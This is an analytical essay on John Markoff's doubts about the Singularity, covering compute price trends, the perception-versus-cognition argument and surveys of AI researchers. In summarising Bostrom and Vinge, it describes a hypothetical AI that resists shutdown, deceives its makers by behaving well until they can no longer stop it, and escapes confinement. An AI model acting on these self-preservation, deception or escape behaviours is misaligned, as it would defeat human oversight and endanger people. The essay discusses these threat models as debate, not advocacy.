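# John Markoff's Doubts About the Singularity and Superintelligence

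## What Markoff was arguing against

John Markoff is an American journalist who began writing about technology in 1977 and covered it for The New York Times from 1988 to 2016. His books include *Cyberpunk* (1991), a study of computer hackers written with Katie Hafner, and *What the Dormouse Said* (2005), on the counterculture and the personal computer. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2015), he told the history of artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics through the people who designed the machines. Some technologists of the time expected machines to surpass human intelligence within a few decades and change life faster than anyone could foresee, an event they called the Singularity. Others feared that such machines would threaten human existence. Markoff thought both groups were wrong, at least about what would happen within his readers' lifetimes.

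Perkowitz (2016), in *Removing Humans from the AI Loop*, a review for the Los Angeles Review of Books, described the Singularity as a small part of the book's larger story about AI. Much of Markoff's case has to be pieced together from articles, essays and interviews from 2015 and 2016, where he made it briefly and sometimes off the cuff.

### From the intelligence explosion to the Singularity

The reasoning behind both the hope and the fear goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician. In 1965 Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, its successor could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion.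 He thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century and that it would be the last invention they need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good assumed that the gains would keep coming. But if each new machine improves on its predecessor by half as much as the predecessor improved on the machine before it, the improvements add up to no more than twice the first one. An explosion requires gains that grow, hold steady, or at least shrink more slowly than that. Whether they would is still the central question. The answer depends on how hard design becomes, and the price of computer chips does not settle that.

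The computer scientist and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, gave the idea its usual name and its first well-known dates. He quoted Good's passage and defined the Singularity as the point where "our old models must be discarded", because greater-than-human minds would be driving events. Vinge saw four ways to get there: computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, large networks that wake up together with their users, links between person and computer so close that the pair counts as one superhuman mind, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend on better hardware, and its steady progress led him to expect the event within thirty years. A colleague had pointed out that enthusiasts had been making similar promises about AI for thirty years, so Vinge was more specific and said he would be surprised if the Singularity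 happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge wrote that if the Singularity came, the physical extinction of the human race was "one possibility". He doubted that anyone could prevent it by confining the machine, since a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would find a way out. Rules strict enough to control the machine would also make it less able than rivals without them, he argued, so competition would favor the more dangerous design. Vinge acknowledged that the Singularity might never come. In that case, he wrote, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, and Markoff reported something similar in 2015.

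Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and AI researcher, turned the idea into a hopeful forecast with a timetable. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass a demanding form of the Turing test by conversing in text without anyone being able to tell it from a person. Kurzweil treats this as the arrival of human-level AI. The Singularity proper would come around 2045, when people merge with AI by connecting their brains to artificial neurons in the cloud and multiply their intelligence millions of times. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) kept both dates. Kurzweil bases them on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that computing and other information technologies become exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. He considers Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years,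 only one instance of this. He uses "singularity" as a metaphor, claiming that people with today's brains cannot comprehend what follows, not that the rate of change becomes infinite.

In *When Is the Singularity?*, an April article for the Times, Markoff (2016) wrote that Kurzweil expected machines to outstrip human capabilities in 2045, but did not mention Kurzweil's 2029 date for a machine passing the Turing test. According to Kurzweil, a machine able to pass that test would already be far beyond the best humans in most fields, and would have to hide this to pass. Markoff's description therefore fits 2029 better than 2045. The omission matters when judging Kurzweil's forecasts, because a critic who refutes the 2045 forecast has not yet addressed the 2029 one.

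Markoff had already covered the debate in The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), a report on a private meeting of AI researchers that February at Asilomar, on Monterey Bay in California. The researchers met there because biologists had used the same site in 1975 to discuss the hazards of gene splicing. Markoff traced the intelligence explosion to Good and the Singularity to Vinge, and contrasted Kurzweil's promise of longer life and greater wealth with the alarm of William Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. The researchers generally discounted the prospect of "highly centralized superintelligences". They worried more about criminals exploiting AI, about jobs, and about robots that can kill autonomously, which they believed existed already or soon would. Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who organized the meeting, compared talk of a Singularity to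 the religious idea of the Rapture.

Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University did not leave Asilomar reassured. He had arrived thinking Joy and Kurzweil "far off in their predictions," but he told Markoff that the meeting made him want to speak out more, above all about the mass of personal data that companies and governments were collecting. Still, the general opinion at Asilomar resembled the position Markoff took six years later, when he was skeptical about superintelligence and uneasy about machines that make decisions on their own.

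### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term as an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in almost every field, and he left open whether it would be conscious. Most of his argument concerns goals. He holds that a system's ability to achieve its goals is separate from what those goals are, so great intelligence does not by itself bring concern for human welfare. He adds that a system pursuing almost any goal will do better if it keeps running, keeps its goal unchanged, improves its own abilities and acquires more resources.

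Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would have reason to stop people from switching it off and to turn the matter they need to live into paperclips. It could do this without hating anyone or being aware of anything. Picking a nicer goal is not enough, because a goal that sounds harmless may have a disastrous literal solution. For example, a machine told to make people smile could paralyze their faces into a grin. Engineers ordinarily find and correct such mistakes, but he feared that an intelligence explosion would leave no time for correction, and that a clever enough machine would behave well until its makers could no longer stop it.

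Bostrom said in the preface that his argument did not assume a breakthrough was close. In *Letter from Utopia*, an interview about the book, he said that if AI research achieved its original ambition, that would arguably be the most important event in human history and could put humanity's existence at risk.

Famous people soon made the subject front-page news. In August 2014 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Shermer (2017) reprints the post in *Apocalypse A.I*. That October, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Musk guessed that AI was probably the biggest existential threat and said that in building it "we are summoning the demon". In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". According to Edge's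 *Book excerpt* (2016), he feared the stage at which machines can improve themselves without human help, the same explosion Good had described. In January 2015 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wrote in a question-and-answer session on Reddit, "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He expected machines to take over many jobs first and to become a serious concern only some decades later.

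The Financial Times later described Hawking and Musk as echoing Bostrom. In Musk's case, the influence is clear from his tweet. But their remarks were only a sentence or two long, so anyone who knew the subject only through them would have learned Bostrom's conclusion but not his reasoning.

Kurzweil and the people issuing warnings agreed that machines could surpass human beings, but they disagreed about what would happen next. Kurzweil expects AI to become "an extension of ourselves", so humanity would have no separate rival to lose to, although he concedes that human survival is in question if the transition goes badly. Bostrom worried about a system that stays separate and pursues an aim its makers chose carelessly. Kurzweil's dates also depend on computing continuing to get cheaper on schedule. A slowdown would delay them but would not affect Bostrom's claim, which is conditional.

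### What Markoff denied

In *The Next Wave*, a July 2015 conversation for the website Edge, Markoff (2015) disagreed with both the hopeful and the fearful. He began with people like Kurzweil, who held that "we're on the brink of self-aware machines", then turned to Gates, Musk and Hawking, who spoke of an existential threat. "I simply don't see it", he said. He thought that their argument was all about the exponential progress of the semiconductor industry, and that this progress had paused. This is a fair reply to Kurzweil, who bases his forecast on the falling price of computation. It is a much weaker reply to Hawking, who was worried about machines that improve themselves, and it does not address what a machine's goals would be.

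Markoff's reading of his opponents relied heavily on the term "self-aware". Two months earlier, Markoff (2015), in *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away*, had summed up the fear of Musk, Hawking and Gates as one of "self-aware machines out to do harm to the human race". He opened the article with the malevolent robots of two recent films, then described how clumsy real robots are. Of the remarks he quoted, only Musk's about a demon suggests malice, and none mentions self-awareness. The idea had a serious precedent in Vinge, who wrote of computers waking up, but Bostrom had dropped it. In *A Difficult Topic*, written for Edge, Bostrom (2015) had complained about the habit of turning a complex new idea into a familiar cliché and then discussing movies. He was not writing about Markoff, but the complaint applies to Markoff's article. By April 2016 Markoff was describing the fear more accurately,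 as one of superintelligent machines that "might not be favorably disposed to humanity".

Someone who rejects the warnings about superintelligent machines may be denying that such machines are possible, that they are near, or that they would be dangerous. Each claim needs its own evidence, and Markoff seldom distinguished between them.

Markoff did not deny that such machines are possible. *The Transhuman Condition* (Markoff, 2015), an extract from his book published in Harper's Magazine, mentions engineers who believed they were closing in on a self-aware machine of human or greater intelligence, but leaves the outcome open with the words "Whether or not this goal is ever achieved". The summary at the head of the April 2016 article also leaves it open, saying that people will not be obsolete "for a long time, if ever", an opinion it attributes to most researchers.

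Markoff repeatedly denied that a Singularity or general machine intelligence was near. Zicari (2016), in *Machines of Loving Grace. Interview with John Markoff*, asked him whether he shared the concerns of technology leaders such as Musk, who had suggested regulating AI. "I share their concerns", Markoff replied, but he did not accept the assertion that the world might be on the cusp of a Singularity or of a rapid advance to general intelligence. His two main reasons were the stalling price of transistors and the lack of progress in machine thinking as opposed to machine perception. Markoff (2015), in *Our Masters, Slaves or Partners?*, saw no evidence that machines were about to think "in a human sense", yet in the same sentence he expected AI soon to imitate much of what humans do "both physically and intellectually". He seems not to have noticed how much this concedes, since Bostrom's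 argument requires only a good enough imitation.

In a 2015 public interview with Todd Bishop of the technology news site GeekWire, Markoff said that if he had to pick an existential threat, it would be genetic engineering rather than AI. He named CRISPR/Cas9, a tool for cutting and rewriting DNA, and gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population. He thought such tools would make it easy to edit the human germline, the DNA that parents pass to their children. He called this his "glib answer" and did not compare how much damage each technology could do. The ranking makes most sense as another judgment about timing, since laboratories already had CRISPR but not thinking machines.

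Markoff did consider some machines dangerous. In the same interview he told Bishop that people were beginning to hand decisions to software without thinking about the consequences, and that machines that decide whom to kill raise "very deep questions". He told Zicari that regulation was "an obvious response" to the risks of autonomy, a machine's power to decide and act without a person approving each step. His doubts concerned the largest danger, the loss of everything, and they rested entirely on his view that superintelligence was unlikely to arrive soon. Murray Shanahan, a professor of robotics at Imperial College London whose book Perkowitz reviewed alongside Markoff's, also thought it unlikely that AI would turn monstrous. Shanahan concluded that the possibility still deserved attention, because the stakes were so high and because a machine's conduct would depend on its "reward function",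 the measure of success that its designers give it to maximize.

Near the end of the Edge conversation, Markoff made a different argument. He said the argument that machines will replace people "doesn't matter if it doesn't happen in our lifetime". That is a reasonable view of what should trouble a man in his sixties, but it fails as a reply to a warning about human extinction. The warning is largely about people not yet born, and a problem that takes decades to solve is one to start on early.

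Markoff seems never to have answered Bostrom by name. His articles and interviews of 2015 and 2016 repeatedly mention Musk, Hawking and Gates but not Bostrom, and the Harper's extract does not mention him either. Markoff may have left Bostrom out of his book because he finished it at the end of 2013, as he recalled in Synced's *Interview with John Markoff* (2017), some months before *Superintelligence* came out. That does not explain his later silence. *Superintelligence* was a Times bestseller in 2014, as Khatchadourian noted in The New Yorker (*The Doomsday Invention*, 2015), and both men had contributed to the same Edge collection on thinking machines.

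## The hardware argument: has exponential growth ended?

Markoff argued that the forecast of a Singularity had lost its support because it depends on computing becoming exponentially cheaper, and the price of a transistor, the electronic switch inside every chip, had stopped falling. In the Edge conversation of July 2015, he said this had happened "in the last two years", or since about 2013. He thought everything that had come out of Silicon Valley during his career depended on the cost of computing falling faster and faster. "I suddenly discovered it was over", he said, then softened this to a pause. He predicted that the world of 2045 would look more like that of 2015 "than you think".

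In his Times article of April 2016, Markoff cited an approaching physical limit instead of the price he had discussed in 2015, which had already stopped falling. He wrote that Moore's Law seemed about to stall because transistors would soon consist of a few atoms each and could shrink no further. He took this as further evidence that there would be no quick path to thinking machines.

Transistors can keep shrinking without getting cheaper. If a new manufacturing process doubles the number of transistors on a slice of silicon but also doubles the cost of producing the slice, each transistor costs the same as before. On his technology blog, Irving Wladawsky-Berger discussed Markoff's remarks and quoted a 2015 Economist article reporting that new chip factories cost more than $6 billion and that transistors could still get smaller but were "now getting more expensive". That report makes Markoff's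 claim about price believable for the years he was describing. But he gave no price figures, and two years is a short time to detect the end of a fifty-year trend.

### Why the growth rate matters so much

Suppose that a dollar bought one unit of computing in 2015. If that amount doubles every two years, a dollar will buy about 32,800 units in 2045, after 15 doublings. If it doubles every four years, a dollar will buy only about 180 units, after seven and a half doublings. Halving the pace therefore leaves a dollar buying less than 1 percent as much computing in 2045. Markoff did not need to show that growth had ended, because a lasting slowdown would be enough to invalidate a timetable based on the old rate.

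But a slowdown only postpones the result. At the four-year pace, a dollar still buys 32,800 units in 2075. If growth stops for five years and then returns to the old pace, a dollar buys about 5,800 units in 2045 and 32,800 in 2050. The length of the pause therefore matters a great deal, and Markoff could not have known it in 2015.

The example also leaves out how much computing power intelligence requires. Kurzweil (2006) estimated that reproducing the functions of a human brain would take 10^16 calculations per second, while the roboticist Hans Moravec put it at 10^14. This hundredfold difference alone could move a forecast by about 13 years at the two-year pace, or 27 at the four-year pace.

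### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil had answered Markoff's objection nine years before Markoff made it. He considers the integrated circuit the fifth technology to sustain exponential growth in computing, after the punched-card machines of the 1890 American census, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. When one technology nears its limits, he argues, researchers put more effort into finding the next. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could make them no smaller, and then transistors, previously a niche part for radios, replaced them. In 2006 Kurzweil cited Intel's prediction that the key features of transistors would be a few atoms wide by 2022. He agreed that Moore's Law would end then, and expected three-dimensional molecular computing to come next.

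Kurzweil's forecast already included the physical limit that Markoff cites. Markoff's claim that the Singularity depends on Moore's Law is wrong about Kurzweil, whose law of accelerating returns covers more than transistors.

Markoff knew of this reply. He told Edge that Kurzweil believed in "interlocked curves", with something else taking over after silicon, but said, "Maybe he's right, but right now that's not what's going on". It was reasonable to want evidence, because Kurzweil's pattern consists of five technologies in about a century and doesn't show when a sixth will arrive. A ten-year gap between two technologies would hardly show on a graph of the whole century, but it could delay the Singularity by a decade.

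Kurzweil also made the bolder claim that the growth itself was speeding up. According to Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, a talk from the early 2000s, the amount of computing a dollar buys doubled every three years at the start of the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and in less than a year by the time of the talk. Doubling every year from 2015 to 2045 would multiply that amount by about a billion.

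### What happened to the price of computing

The best recent figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI. It estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by about 49 percent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. This is a little faster than the traditional two years and much slower than Kurzweil's claim of less than one, although his figure covered computers in general. The estimate doesn't fit Markoff's or Kurzweil's account very well, because computing for AI is still getting cheaper exponentially, but without the acceleration Kurzweil described.

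Performance per dollar was almost flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to the new Blackwell chips. An observer in mid-2024 with a year and a half of data could have declared that progress had ended, much as Markoff had done with two years of data. The figures start in 2023, so they do not rule out a long pause after he spoke.

They also do not show that he was wrong about transistors, because designers can make a chip better at AI without making its transistors cheaper, for example by devoting more of them to the arithmetic that AI uses. Faster memory and better connections between chips help too. Including these improvements, Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for running AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold.

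Meanwhile, companies were buying far more chips. The computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it increases 32,800-fold in about six and a half years, which would take thirty years if it doubled every two years. But Moore's Law made computing cheaper, while most of this growth came from spending more money. Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year. If the two trends cover the same models, cheaper computing accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.4 a year, close to Epoch AI's figure for chips.

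The 2015 Economist article had already said that the question for data centers and supercomputers was now how many transistors "can be fitted economically into a warehouse", rather than how many fit on a chip. In a summary on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page, Josh You put Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Markoff was looking at the price of each component shortly before the quantity bought began to matter more.

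### Cheaper answers from better software

Better software also reduces the computing a task needs. Kurzweil acknowledged in his Edge talk that software was improving, but thought it took much longer than hardware to double. Recent figures suggest the reverse. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell about 13-fold a year, six times faster than the price of computing. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents per question with an OpenAI model. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents per question.

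Chips alone cannot explain a fall of this size, but software may not account for all the rest. The estimate is based on the prices customers pay, and Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. The fall does slow with time, from about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score to 4.7-fold two years later. Nils Lehr, commenting on the article, suggested that AI companies may also be keeping prices low by selling at a loss.

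The result also depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.2-fold on another. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Louis Zhu (2026) found from the listed prices of more than 3,000 models that the price of AI of constant quality roughly halved each year. When he left out tests whose questions might have leaked into the models' training data, his estimate changed by more than half. He also found that the cost of a completed task had stopped falling. Newer models work through a problem at length before answering, and the amount of text they process grew faster than its price fell.

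Zhu's result is the best recent support for Markoff's general suspicion that falling prices do not translate directly into results. But it does not support his argument about transistors, because buyers now pay for models that do much more work on each task. Both studies found that the price of a fixed level of ability fell rapidly.

### Does an intelligence explosion need Moore's Law?

Markoff's conclusion requires that AI stop improving when transistors stop getting cheaper. Good's intelligence explosion doesn't depend on cheaper transistors, because a better design may consist entirely of software. If a new method does the same work with half the computing, a company that adopts it has in effect doubled its stock of chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports, for example, that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with almost 90 times fewer parameters,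 the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Its makers achieved this by selecting and cleaning the training data.

But OLMo caught up with an existing model, and Roodman and Bye measured the falling cost of matching scores that some model had already reached. An intelligence explosion would have to go beyond the best existing machines, and computing may matter more for that than for catching up. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling, the use of ever more computing, "the key to AI progress", though it also counts better algorithms and data as important. Researchers also need computing to find better algorithms, because they have to train models to test their ideas. If those experiments must keep getting larger, a shortage of chips would slow software progress too.

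The main disagreement is over how far software can improve on a fixed stock of chips. Even if Markoff was right that the price of transistors had stopped falling, that would not rule out the Singularity, because spending could keep growing and software could keep improving without cheaper transistors.

### The limits of money, energy and demand

Spending cannot grow like this forever. A company that spends $1 billion on training a model and raises that 3.5-fold each year would be spending $525 billion after five years. The largest AI data centers are already close to one gigawatt, enough to power roughly a million American homes. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the initial cost of a one-gigawatt data center at $38 billion.

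The supply of chips is another limit. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023. If the computing used to train one model keeps growing fivefold a year, it will take up a growing share of the world's chips until its growth has to slow. After that, growth will depend much more on how quickly chips improve and get cheaper. Markoff's question about the price of hardware could then matter more than it has during the spending boom.

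The economist John Quiggin has a different reason for doubt. In *Singularity draft review* (2005), a review of Kurzweil's book that he posted as John Q, he asked what people would do with all the cheap computing. He republished the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*. The new subtitle is a joke that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away, but the review offers no argument for that figure. The review doesn't support Markoff's premise either. In 2005 Quiggin saw no sign that computer technology was slowing noticeably, and he thought Moore's Law was the only part of Kurzweil's case worth taking seriously.

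Quiggin's answer depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. With an elasticity of 1.5, halving the price of computing leads people to buy about 2.8 times as much and spend 41 percent more on it, so computing takes over a growing share of the economy and growth speeds up. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy only 1.4 times as much and spend 29 percent less. Computing becomes almost free, and the rest of the economy carries on as before. Growth keeps its familiar pace only if the elasticity is very close to one, which Quiggin compares to a knife-edge. He adds that for some problems, like weather forecasting, each equal improvement takes exponentially more computing, so even Moore's Law at full speed would bring only steady progress.

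In 2005 Quiggin put the elasticity slightly above one. By November 2026, in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, he thought it a bit more plausible that AI would transform fields such as coding and mathematics but leave others largely untouched. In that case, he thought, most of the money invested in giant data centers would be lost. He cited a chart by Paul Kedrosky of AI spending leveling off, but conceded that "no one can tell for sure". Anthropic's rising bills do not settle the matter, because a supplier's willingness to spend doesn't show that customers will repay the money.

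Markoff's prediction about 2045 has held up so far by one broad measure, economic growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* found no increase in the growth rate of the American economy between 2002 and 2024. Growth passed 3.5 percent only in 2004, during a housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil himself acknowledged a "productivity puzzle" in his 2024 book. But a fast-growing industry can take years to show up clearly in such figures. An industry that starts at 2 percent of the economy and grows by 70 percent a year, a rate Quiggin used for digital communications, would add 1.4 percentage points to growth in the first year and almost 16 in the sixth, if demand kept up and the rest of the economy did not grow.

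## The thinking argument: can machines only perceive?

Markoff's other main reason for doubting that superintelligence was near was that AI research had made progress in perception but not in cognition. In the Edge conversation of July 2015, he called recent advances in pattern recognition dramatic and credited them largely to deep learning, a method in which many-layered networks learn from large numbers of examples. Machines were learning to recognize objects, make sense of scenes and understand speech. But he said of cognition, "We haven't made any breakthroughs in planning and thinking". Later that year he told Bishop that computers were beginning to see, speak and listen, but "they are not beginning to think".

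Markoff also argued that because researchers had hardly begun on thinking, machines that out-think people must be far away. That follows only if the methods that worked for perception would not work for reasoning, and he gave no argument for this. He even counted understanding language as pattern recognition, and the systems that now write computer programs and mathematical proofs grew out of that work. They are deep networks that first learned to predict text.

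### Doors, arrows and Go

Markoff told Edge about the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency for robots that could work in a disaster zone like the Fukushima nuclear plant. Each robot had an hour for eight tasks, such as driving a vehicle, opening a door and climbing stairs. He said there were 25 teams and seemed to place the finals in Florida, confusing them with the preliminary trials held there in 2013. The finals were in Southern California in June 2015. A US Defense Department news story, *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (2015), gives the number of teams as 23, while Carnegie Mellon University, whose robot came third, gave it as 24.

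Markoff was right that only three robots completed every task. Carnegie Mellon gives their times as 44 minutes 28 seconds, 50 minutes 26 seconds and 55 minutes 15 seconds. Markoff estimated a person would need about five minutes.

He said that most of the robots failed at the door, and he repeated a joke by the roboticist Rodney Brooks: "If you're worried about the Terminator, just keep your door closed." This part of his account is doubtful. KAIST, the winning team's university in South Korea, lists the door as the third task, not the second, and says that each task earned one point. According to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy*, ten teams scored more than half the points. Their robots, with at least five points each, had almost certainly got past the door, and some with fewer points probably had too.

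The robots were also improving quickly. The Vision Systems Design article *Google's Schaft humanoid robot wins DARPA Robotics Challenge* lists the scores from the 2013 trials, where Team KAIST earned 8 points and the winner earned 27. Eighteen months later, KAIST won on a much harder course.

The contest was good evidence that machines were clumsy, but the door was a poor test of whether they could reason. People supervised the robots over a deliberately bad radio link and told them which tasks to do. A robot stuck at the door had trouble locating the handle, gripping it or staying upright, not working out that it should open the door.

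Markoff's second example came from the Allen Institute, an AI research center in Seattle that was building programs to take school tests. He told Bishop that 40 or 50 percent of the questions, even at fourth- or fifth-grade level, included a picture. A program had to interpret the diagram and relate it to the question, and the researchers showed him that theirs had trouble recognizing arrows. Relating a diagram to a question takes reasoning, but recognizing an arrow is perception, where Markoff saw real progress. The example shows how limited these programs were in 2015 and how hard it is to separate perceiving from thinking in practice.

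In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In his Times article the next month, Markoff attributed the win to advances in pattern recognition, but that was only part of the explanation. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how one network suggested promising moves, another judged who was winning, and a search procedure used both to explore possible continuations before choosing a move. Looking ahead like this is a form of planning, which Markoff had said was not advancing. He still had good reason not to treat the win as a sign that general thinking machines were close. Go has fixed rules and players can see the whole board, so a program can simulate the results of any move exactly, which is possible for few problems outside games.

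### Does AI need a theory of the brain?

Markoff also wrote in the April 2016 article that biologists did not fully understand the basic mechanisms of intelligence, so computers had no good model of it to simulate. This is a reasonable objection to Kurzweil, who expected researchers to get much of the software for human-level AI by reverse-engineering the brain. The objection does not work against people who expect machines to reach similar results by other means.

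MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, a set of excerpts from 32 essays by computer scientists and software engineers, contains several replies. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the risks of smarter-than-human AI.) Joscha Bach observed that airplanes were not limited to the speed of the fastest birds. Marti Hearst doubted that anyone would soon build a "stand-alone sentient brain", but she credited progress in speech recognition to data, storage and fast networks rather than to a better understanding of human cognition. Brooks thought fears of runaway AI were "not even remotely well grounded". Yet backpropagation, the procedure deep networks use to learn from their errors, worked even though, as he pointed out, researchers had always known that it is not what happens inside people's heads.

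Without a theory, nobody could say in 2015 exactly what machines were missing or how long it would take to develop. Brooks wrote of one line of research that "we really have no idea how hard it will be". This uncertainty is a reason to distrust precise dates, but not to favor late dates over early ones.

### A history of broken promises

Markoff put more weight on the field's past predictions. He told Bishop that in 1956 John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", and his colleagues had thought of AI as a summer project. In 1958 The New York Times reported Navy plans for a "thinking machine" that would use the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's neural networks. The newspaper expected the work to take about a year and cost about $100,000. In the early 1960s McCarthy told the Pentagon that a machine with human-level intelligence was ten years away. "They're overpromising again",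 Markoff said in 2015.

The record of failed forecasts is good evidence about the people who make them. McCarthy was asking for money, and it is sensible to trust dates less when they come from people in that position. But the record cannot show how far away thinking machines are, because until one exists, every forecast whose date has passed will have failed, whether the machine is five years away or five hundred.

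Pessimists have been wrong too. Brooks recalled that in the thirty years between backpropagation and deep learning, many researchers were sure backpropagation had no future. *AI Perception vs Reality*, a report chapter that Brooks chaired, describes 70 years of excessive hype "against a background of constant delivery of new and important technologies".

### What AI researchers expected

In April 2016 Markoff wrote that a "vast majority" of AI researchers were skeptical of the idea of an intelligence explosion, but he cited no survey. Three surveys from around that time had different results, partly because their questions differed.

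For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people to take a survey in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies. They asked when there would be an even chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2040 overall and 2050 among the 29 respondents from a list of the hundred most cited AI researchers. About two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. These people were more likely than most to take the subject seriously.

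Grace, Salvatier, Dafoe and colleagues began the survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018) the month after Markoff's article. They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. The combined forecast gave an even chance that, by 2061, unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. But when they asked about fully automating every occupation instead, the date was 2138. A small change of wording moved the date by 77 years, so none of these dates deserves much trust.

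The survey also asked about an intelligence explosion, presenting the argument that once AI does nearly all research, progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Of those who answered, 29 percent thought the argument was likely to be broadly correct, 21 percent gave it about an even chance, and 50 percent thought it was unlikely.

Markoff's best support came that September from Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute. *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity* (Etzioni, 2016) reports a survey that asked 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense, would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, 67.5 percent said it was more than 25 years away and 25 percent said never. The other 7.5 percent expected it within 25 years, but none expected it within ten.

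So most researchers probably agreed with Markoff that superintelligence was not close. His headline made a bolder claim, "Probably Not in Your Lifetime", and the article called it a misconception that computers would outstrip human capabilities within many of our lifetimes. The forecast of 2061 does not support that claim, since a reader who was 30 in 2016 would then be 75.

Researchers have since moved their predicted dates earlier. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, who gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. They still put the even chance of automating every occupation at 2116. Wallace-Wells (2025) noted in *We're already living in the post-A.I. future* that between a third and a half of the researchers thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that AI would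 lead to human extinction or something equally bad.

### Markoff since 2016

Markoff kept writing about the choice between replacing and assisting people. According to the University of Maryland's *Shneiderman's human-computer interaction advocacy profiled in The New York Times*, in May 2020 he profiled Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who opposes "blindly automating tasks with computers". In that profile, Markoff was reporting Shneiderman's views rather than his own.

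Markoff's fullest comments since ChatGPT's release come from a May 2023 interview for the first episode of Emerson Collective's podcast *Technically Optimistic*. He called the new language models a "phase change" and was struck by how quickly they had spread. In February, three months after ChatGPT came out, he had heard two radio hosts in a small New Zealand resort joking about chatbots. He used the models in his writing but checked everything, because they were "profoundly error prone". When he asked ChatGPT for a short biography of a former colleague, all four of its main points were wrong.

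When asked how convinced he was of AI's future impact, Markoff answered, "I'm so skeptical." He compared the early programs that let language models carry out tasks on their own to dancing dogs, meaning that they made great demonstrations but did not work yet. This was a fair judgment at the time. He did not return to his distinction between perception and cognition, and he declined to say how things would turn out. He said that any prediction in Silicon Valley more than two or three years ahead might as well be science fiction. By that standard, his own forecast about 2045, made thirty years in advance, deserves no more confidence than Kurzweil's.

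He had also begun to doubt the common assumption that creative jobs were secure. He told Fortin in *Perspectives of an AI Legend* that much of what passes for creativity was perhaps "not as creative as we assumed". He still questioned whether a chatbot could conduct a good interview. Markoff discussed language models again in February 2025, in Core Memory's *On Steve Jobs, Drugs, AI, Risk and the Enduring Magic*, but the podcast's published notes do not include his comments on them. His views on the more capable systems of 2026 are not known.

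### Mathematics and robots since 2015

Within eleven years of the publication of Markoff's book, machines were doing work that is hard to describe as anything but reasoning. Melanie Mitchell noted in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, that AI systems had won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped people solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology.

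The Olympiad requires full proofs, not just answers. Google DeepMind (2024) reported in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* that two of its programs had together solved four of that year's six problems. One of them, AlphaProof, wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, although people first had to translate the problems into Lean. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of that year's six problems, working in ordinary language.

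Finding such a proof means choosing intermediate goals and working toward them, which is planning in the ordinary sense.

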